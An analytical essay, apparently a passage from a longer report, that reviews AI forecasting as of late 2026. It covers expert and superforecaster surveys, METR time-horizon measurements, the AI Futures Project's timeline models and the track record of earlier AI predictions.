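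One question covered the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%. The percentages exaggerate the jump, because the set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. According to a comment on the post, earlier models had together solved three of them, though none had solved more than one. Even so, the experts had expected AI to take five years to reach that score.

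The eighth wave included a similar question about METR's time horizons. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was an hour and a half. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos with three hours and six minutes.

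Getting from there to eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, in line with METR's long-run trend, AI would reach that length in early 2027, about three years before the experts' median forecast. The experts must have expected progress to slow, or doubted that the trend would hold for longer tasks.

Experts were also cautious about mathematics. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Alpöge proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude in November 2026, 14 years before that deadline. Todd (2026) examined a wider set of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress the most and AI experts somewhat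 less. If LEAP's members are making the same mistake about AGI, their 40% chance of AGI by 2050 is too low.

The experts expected large investments in computing, with the combined capacity of the world's largest data centres growing from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030. They also saw an even chance that at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion or more by the end of 2032. That would concentrate wealth among very few people, but the forecast doesn't cover which countries those companies would be in.

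### What rapid progress could do to governments

In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, experts forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit currently classes two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian, and the median expert expected that number to stay about the same through 2040. If AI progress was rapid by 2030, however, the median expert saw about a 25% chance that at least four of the ten would be authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance of at least five, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

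Such a change could upend the world order without any shift in output. America's alliances with Europe and Japan rest partly on shared democratic institutions, and they might not survive if two members became dictatorships. Experts who gave high estimates argued that AI would improve surveillance, censorship and repression. But the question counted only governments, so it is a further guess that authoritarian rule would break an alliance.

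The wave also covered catastrophes that would kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The table shows the median expert's probability that AI would cause one.

| By | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts, without assuming either speed, put the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. A catastrophe on this scale would shift power between states, but probably not towards whoever led in AI. The forecasts are therefore better evidence of the danger of advanced AI than of the advantage of having it first.

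Experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

Experts also forecast when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government cut foreigners off from Claude Fable 5, but the order didn't count because the model had already been released. Still, a foreign government that had come to depend on the model could be worse off losing it than if it had never had it.

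### What experts expect for power between states

The most direct recent survey on AI and the world order comes from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses from people in foreign policy and related fields, collected between April and June 2026. Brandt and Segal asked respondents how widely the ability to build the most advanced AI would have spread by 2035.

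The respondents split almost evenly, with 46% expecting the ability to stay concentrated and 54% expecting it to spread. Only 10% chose a score near the middle of the scale, so most had a definite view. Their disagreement is the same as the one over copying in Davidson's and Sytsma's models. If two or three developers keep the best AI to themselves, their home countries could build a lead, but if dozens have it, no country could stay far ahead for long.

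The percentages are harder to interpret than they look. Respondents moved a slider from 0 to 100, where one end meant that two or three actors could build frontier AI and the other that dozens could. Brandt and Segal divided the answers at the midpoint, but someone who expected eight developers might reasonably have chosen either side. The slider positions also aren't probabilities, so nobody can later check whether the respondents were well calibrated.

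Older respondents were less likely to expect concentration. Among respondents who gave their age, 61% of those aged 35 to 49 expected it, as did 53% of those aged 50 to 64, but only 32% of those aged 65 or over. About 57% of the two younger groups combined expected concentration, so without the oldest respondents the majority would probably have expected it instead. The sample was mostly North American, and only 39% of those who rated their own knowledge of AI technology put it in the top two of five categories.

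Brandt and Segal also asked what would change people's minds:

- More than 60% said that nationalising a leading AI company, or a serious accident, would concentrate AI in fewer hands.
- More than 65% said it would spread further after a major open-source release, or if countries in the Global South pooled their computing power.
- In the event of a conflict between the United States and China, 53% expected more concentration, perhaps because both governments would guard their AI more closely.

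Just over half of respondents expected a few people or companies in the most developed countries to take most of the gains from AI. This supports the third step of the claim, that the gains go mainly to some countries, but it doesn't show whether the United States would gain more than Europe or Japan. If all the rich countries gained equally, the gap between rich and poor countries would widen, but the balance among the rich ones would stay the same. Respondents also thought military use of AI made a war between great powers more likely, mainly because people could lose control of weapons or make rushed decisions.

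Nearly 70% thought that AI companies would gain more political leverage than any other kind of nonstate actor. This is consistent with AI moving power from governments to companies, but a ranking of nonstate actors doesn't show whether companies would gain at the expense of states or whether a government could still overrule them.

The Atlantic Council survey covered power between states more directly. It found that 58% of respondents expected China to be the leading economic power in 2036, while 33% expected the United States to be. Nearly three-quarters expected the United States to have the strongest military. On technological innovation, 47% expected the United States to lead and 44% expected China to. About nine in ten expected the two countries to compete, either as the heads of two blocs or among several centres of power. Only 7% expected the United States to dominate, and 4% expected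 China to.

These forecasts might have little to do with AI. Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin of the Atlantic Council think the majority is probably wrong about China, because growth there has slowed and American growth has been better than expected. They calculate that at 2025 growth rates, China's economy would pass America's in 2041 at market exchange rates. China's economy is already larger at purchasing power parity, so respondents may have disagreed as much about which measure to use as about what will happen.

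Among respondents, 58% expected AGI by 2036 and 58% expected China to lead economically. The share who expected both could be anywhere from 16% to 58%. Those respondents might have thought AGI would help China, help the United States but not quite enough for it to lead, or arrive too late to make a difference by 2036.

The forecasts in both surveys end in the mid-2030s, about 20 years before the deadline for the claim, so they are more relevant to the early stages of a shift than to its eventual size. A country could have an ordinary share of world output in 2035 and be far ahead by 2055 if growth accelerated after AGI arrived.

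### Which steps lack forecasts

Forecasters have also answered questions about AI and rivalry between states. LEAP has run a survey wave on security and geopolitics. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a crowd-forecasting platform that works with the US government, asks which countries will lead in AI research, microelectronics, software and skilled workers. A country could lead in all four without gaining wealth or power from it.

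None of the survey results above gives a probability that AI will move any country's share of world output by eight percentage points by the 2050s. The economists' growth forecasts are the nearest substitute, but they cover only the United States, and a country's share depends just as much on growth elsewhere. If AI raised American growth by two points a year and Chinese growth by three, the American economy would be larger than it would have been without AI, but smaller relative to China's.

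The results also leave out how long a lead would last. Brandt and Segal's respondents forecast how many developers could build advanced AI in 2035, but not how many months would separate them. Three developers within a month of each other would produce a very different world from three separated by five years. The panel's AGI question also didn't cover which country would reach AGI first.

These surveys offer the least support for the final step, from wealth and technology to power over others. None of the published figures gives the chance that an AI leader could disable a rival's nuclear forces, force it to give up territory or draw away its allies. The Atlantic Council's respondents said which country they expected to have the strongest military in 2036, but a country with the strongest military can still fail to coerce its rivals, as the United States did when it alone had the atomic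 bomb.

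## How model-based forecasts produce their dates

A model-based forecast calculates a date for the arrival of AGI from measured trends and a set of assumptions, whereas panels collect people's judgements. Readers can change one of the model's assumptions and see how far the date moves. The best-known such forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a research group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. As of November 2026, every author on the group's latest update thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slowed development.

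### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizons were the main input to the project's forecasts until August 2026. METR gives the same tasks to AI agents and to skilled people, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the average time taken by the people who complete it, though METR relies on experts' estimates for some tasks. Each agent tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it gives an 80% chance.

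Suppose an agent has an 80% horizon of three hours and a 50% horizon of 15 hours. As tasks become five times as long, its odds of success fall by a factor of four, from 4:1 to 1:1. On METR's curve, the odds fall by the same factor with every further fivefold increase in length, so at 75 hours they are 1:4, a 20% chance.

A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, not the odds on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and agents usually finish several times faster. The people METR times are new to the task, as a freelancer would be, so someone who already knew the project would need less time.

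The original tasks are too easy to measure the newest models. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to its abilities. METR then added much longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on a report in The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

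The update also tested judgement, and the models did much worse. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### How far the date moves

The table extends the trend from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026. A working month is 160 hours and a working year is 2,000. The 80% horizon is assumed to be a fifth of the 50% horizon, as in the example above.

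| AI can complete | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A month's task, 50% of the time | July 2027 | January 2028 |
| A month's task, 80% of the time | April 2028 | May 2029 |
| A year's task, 50% of the time | October 2028 | March 2030 |
| A year's task, 80% of the time | July 2029 | July 2031 |

The forecast date for AI completing a year-long task moves by almost three years depending on the growth rate and the success rate used. Recent data support the faster growth rate. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) puts the doubling time for time horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons now grow tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. But the faster growth has lasted only two or three years and could still fall back to the earlier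 rate.

Errors in the starting point matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human timings could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size equals 1.2 doublings and would move every date in the table by about five months at the faster rate and eight months at the slower one.

### Inside the AI Futures Project's model

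A time horizon alone gives no date for superintelligence, because someone has to decide what AI with a given horizon could do. The AI Futures Project's model divides the path into milestones:

- **Automated coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** the company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
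- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence comes after this.

The model starts with forecasts of AI companies' computing power and research staff. It combines computing power and software quality into a single measure, effective compute, in which doubling software efficiency counts the same as doubling the number of chips. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the coding and so speeds up its own improvement, up to the limit set by the company's chips.

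The forecasters must then decide how much effective compute an automated coder would need. In the original version, they extended METR's trend and chose the time horizon an automated coder would have. Kokotajlo first chose an 80% horizon of three years, then lowered it to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. No experiment has shown which horizon is right, and the project has since said that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough.

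After the automated coder arrives, the pace of progress depends largely on research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and interpreting them well. The forecasters assume that a top researcher's taste speeds up progress about four times as much as a typical researcher's. They also have to guess how quickly AI's taste will improve, and Kokotajlo's figure is about 30% higher than his colleague Eli Lifland's. If taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research, the model produces a software intelligence explosion.

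The forecasters also adjust the results by hand. In August the model gave Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures were overconfident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. He also allowed for delays that the model leaves out, and put a 25% chance on their making the step from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI take at least six months.

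### What uplift and revenue added

On 16 August 2026 the AI Futures Project introduced two alternatives to METR's trend. The one it trusts most is coding uplift, which is how fast software engineers at the leading companies work with AI, divided by how fast they work without it. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no speedup, so the simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate.

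Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings and takes 21 months. The table compares his estimates with three others, all with a target of 20 and a start date of mid-August 2026.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the excess | Automated coder arrives |
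|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | April 2030 |

The first row uses the answers from Anthropic's staff survey, and the last uses the bottom of the range in METR's later developer trial. Kokotajlo regards 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. Between two Anthropic surveys seven months apart, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4, which implies a doubling time of two months. The forecasters raised this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

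Uplift has a clearer threshold for an automated coder than time horizon does, but it is harder to measure. Revenue is easy to measure but less closely related to coding ability. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many tests. The forecasters guess the company's revenue when it has an automated coder, and the model converts that guess into a capability score and a date. If the index keeps rising at its recent rate of 15 points a year, a guess of ten times today's revenue would put the automated coder about a year away.

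Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. He chose the main assumptions for each, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their assumptions, but acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The August version also assumed that new methods could improve the AI only after a training run, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. The project clarified that its dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

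### From *AI 2027* to November 2026

The project became widely known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario it published in April of that year. In it, AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent, both in 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median estimates were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and his co-authors' were later still.

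| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast | Lifland's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

The dates moved later in December 2025 mainly because a new model had AI speeding up research less before it could do all the coding. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff would come between late 2027 and mid-2029.

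Then the dates moved earlier. By April, METR had revised its tasks and added newer models, and the models' time horizons were still growing quickly. Lifland cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5, and Kokotajlo cut his to 4. Coding agents had also become much more popular, and by February Anthropic's Claude Code was earning over $2.5 billion a year. The August update moved the forecasts only slightly earlier, and Kokotajlo now put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%.

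The largest change came less than three months later, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. The biggest single reason it gives is METR's study of Anthropic.

After studying Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR found that the combined score of the company's models on many tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, from roughly 15 points a year to 29. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *Former OpenAI Researcher Changes His Position* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, that implies an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 times. With METR's lowest figure of 1.1, the same guess gives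 only 1.08.

An AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 is much larger than Kwa's formula allowed, because the formula attributed most of a doubling to extra chips. METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for that conclusion.

Lifland and colleagues used the estimate in several calculations.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
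|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent improvement in research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| AI's boost to research keeps growing faster with each point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research done by AI keeps rising | late 2027 |
| Staff's reported gains in productivity keep growing exponentially | mid-2028 |

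Most of these five dates rely on METR's study, Anthropic's own figures or both, so they are not independent confirmations. The earliest comes from a model that had just failed an important test. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, its August version had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The miss could mean that the model was wrong, that METR's estimate was too high, or some of each. Lifland and colleagues mostly trusted METR's estimate. They looked for the reason their model had missed but reached no firm conclusion.

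Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. Sentinel, a group that forecasts global risks, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Nextgov/FCW, *'I was seriously wrong'*, 2026). *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that many people are reconsidering their timelines because of METR's report. When many people respond to one report, their new forecasts add little evidence beyond the report itself.

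### Whether the curve has the right shape

A small change in the shape of the curve can matter as much as the choice of doubling time. Suppose AI's time horizon starts at 40 hours and the next doubling takes four months. If every doubling takes four months, the horizon reaches a working year in October 2028. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year in May 2028 and becomes infinite in March 2030. If each takes 10% longer than the one before, it reaches a working year in April 2029.

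METR replies that an exponential trend fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It also sees no sign of growth levelling off. The AI Futures Project considers the shape of the trend seriously uncertain, which is one reason it turned to uplift.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in horizons may have reflected how little difficulty rose over this range more than faster progress. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close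 to what METR assumed, so the finding casts less doubt on recent growth.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that, unlike the Celsius scale, no measure of AI ability has equal steps. If so, whether progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on the measure. This is a good reason to prefer forecasts of concrete events, such as a company laying off its programmers, but the forecaster still has to predict those events from a score.

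That conversion can be badly wrong. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that AI would need a horizon of about six months to double the speed of companies' research. METR estimates that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold when the best measured horizon was about a week.

### Whether benchmarks resemble real work

Most jobs are messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

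If horizons for real work grew as fast as METR's, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster rate. That would push back the forecast dates without refuting the forecasts. But Naam also finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continued, the delay would keep growing.

Epoch AI also tried six leading models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

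METR accepts much of this criticism. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their scores dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. But it found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from different levels. The AI Futures Project responded by adding uplift and revenue, which depend on whether AI helps with real work. One of the forecasters has pointed out that leading AI companies now earn more than *AI 2027* predicted.

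The November forecast weakens that answer. The score behind METR's 1.9-fold estimate comes mostly from tests with clear goals and checkable results, so the forecast again depends on whether progress on such tests carries over to research that needs judgement. In September, METR (2026) thought Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step forward on checkable tasks but was still unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

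### How few data points there are

Few of METR's original tasks took people many hours, and METR had often only estimated how long those took. Its measurements were therefore least reliable for the most capable models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval covers 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the faster rate.

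The growth rate is steadier because it depends on many models over several years. ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human timings in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best human testers, the measured lengths of those tasks would be too short compared with those of easier tasks, and AI's progress would look slower than it was.

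The November forecasts rest on less evidence, about a year of unusually fast progress at one company. Another six months of data could show whether the acceleration was a lasting change or a burst from a few good models.

### Why these dates come so much earlier than the panel's

The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 50% chance by around 2057. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher about 30 years earlier than that later date, partly because it would be easier to build than LEAP's AGI, which has to be good at every mostly non-physical occupation and not just AI research.

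Top-expert-dominating AI is a much closer match to LEAP's AGI. It has to equal the top experts rather than beat just 90% of professionals, but it doesn't have to meet LEAP's cost limit or cover every occupation. The project gives it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while LEAP's figures imply less than a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Definitions therefore explain only a small part of the difference between the forecasts.

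The project also assumes that nobody slows development down, whereas the panel's forecasts allow for a slowdown. If the project's figure were 50% and there were a 40% chance of a slowdown that would rule out such AI before 2028, the overall chance would be 0.6 × 50%, or 30%. That is still higher than the panel's figure for a date eight years later. The timing of the forecasts also explains little of the gap. LEAP's experts answered in April and May 2026, before METR's study, but the project already expected an automated coder between 2028 and 2030.

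Most of the gap is therefore real disagreement, and it begins with the next few years, since the panel's forecast for time horizons was already about three years behind METR's long-run trend. The project's forecasters also expect AI to speed up its own development and soon afterwards become good at nearly everything else. Someone who doubts either step can accept METR's measurements and still expect AGI decades later. The groups' membership also differs, since LEAP recruited experts from many fields, while people who expect AI to change the world soon are more likely to work at the AI Futures Project.

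If the project is right, there would be more than 25 years before the mid-2050s for the other three steps towards a new world order to happen. If AGI arrives in 2057, it will come too late to affect the outcome by the mid-2050s. But an early date would not guarantee a long national lead. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method, and perhaps the model itself.

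## How accurate recent AI forecasts have been

We won't know for years whether LEAP's experts or the AI Futures Project's forecasters are closer to the right date for AGI, but many older AI forecasts can already be checked. Since about 2021, most forecasts of AI's test scores have been too low. People have more often overestimated how much AI would change jobs, products and daily life.

### The 2022 tournament

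Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about risks up to 2100, and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities that each group had given to four AI results that then happened, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

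| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four results depended on language models getting better, so anyone who underestimated those models was likely to be wrong about all four. The table is therefore strong evidence that the forecasters made one large mistake, but much weaker evidence that they made four separate ones. The chance of all four results happening would be about one in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and about one in 500 on the experts' figures, but only if the results had been independent.

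Superforecasters had already underestimated AI progress in 2021, when the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had a group of them on Hypermind predict progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. They expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, and it reached 68%. Steinhardt's own predictions and the Metaculus crowd's were better calibrated, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

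The tournament's participants expected too much of climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times. Both technologies need expensive plants and paying customers, while a better model is enough to raise an AI test score.

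Across the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or figures that change slowly, so their success is a poor reason to extend AI trends by decades.

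### Whether short-term accuracy identifies the right long-term view

The tournament did not show whose views on long-term risk deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others, and the correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero and not statistically significant.

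Short-term skill may still be useful for long-term questions. The 38 questions covered carbon capture and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and being right about the price of hydrogen may have little to do with being right about superintelligence. Someone could also underestimate language models and still judge correctly what a much more powerful AI would do. But neither side in the argument about AI risk can cite this tournament as proof that its members forecast better.

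More of the questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### A survey that looked accurate in 2023

How accurate a forecast looks can depend on when someone checks it. In 2016 Katja Grace, who later led the surveys by AI Impacts, asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, checked the answers about seven years later. By his count, six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, found that the researchers had expected AI to reach nine milestones by then and that it had reached ten. He gave their forecasts a Brier score of 0.19. The score would have worsened to 0.26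 if every forecast had been 1.5 times as far away, and to 0.27 if every forecast had been correspondingly sooner.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and the forecasts were much less accurate this time. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. The researchers surveyed had given AI less than a 10% chance of reaching eight of the nine so soon. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey and reached five milestones that they had expected to take four to ten years. They also predicted that AI would play poker at World Series level in 2027, although a program had already beaten top players in 2019.

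Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date, so they say "five to ten years" whenever they are asked about something that seems moderately hard. The evidence partly supports him. In the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had repeated the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to the same date. The numbers of years given in 2016 happened to fit what came next.

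The 2016 survey also looks less impressive now than it did in 2023. Its respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal by 2066, and in 2023 nobody could yet say they were wrong. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, so that forecast was about 40 years too late. But they also expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and in 2023 it still couldn't.

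AI may be an unusually hard subject to forecast. Metaculus's forecasts beat a simple statistical baseline by 1.25 points on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, but by only 0.88 points on the 56 of them about AI, according to figures that Alexander cites. However, those 56 questions may just have been harder than the rest.

### Forecasts for a single year

Forecasts in a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, were much more accurate, though they covered a shorter period. At the end of 2024, AI Digest asked people to predict AI's scores a year later. The table compares the median forecasts with the results, according to Epoch AI.

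| Test | Score when people answered | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

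The largest miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents expected the tasks to be hard and did not extend the trend in scores. Others thought companies would avoid reporting a high score because it would suggest their models were dangerous.

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right partly by luck, because early and late respondents made opposite errors that partly cancelled out. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). During that time, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that this score was already above the median forecast of people who had answered before the announcement. Their median turned out to be about 30 percentage points too low. People who answered after the announcement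 overreacted, and their median was about 10 points too high.

The respondents also followed AI unusually closely, since AI Digest recruited most of the 421 through its newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The survey can't show whether they understood AI better than the tournament's superforecasters or just happened to expect faster progress in a year when progress was fast.

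Even among these respondents, long-term views had little to do with how accurate their forecasts were. Those who expected such machines by 2030 did slightly worse on the five tests than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI's explanation is that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades, disagree mainly about how well test scores measure progress towards AGI. Two such people could predict the same scores and still expect AGI to arrive decades apart, so no test score would settle their disagreement.

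The respondents did worse on questions about the world outside the laboratory:

- They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times 12) of $16 billion by the end of 2025. It was $30.4 billion.
- They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. About 0.6% did.
- They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help create biological, chemical or nuclear threats from medium to high. It did.

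The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey gave people an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents were doubling or tripling revenue, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. 76.5% of these ranges contained it on FrontierMath but only 57.7% did on revenue, so the revenue forecasts were too confident as well as too low.

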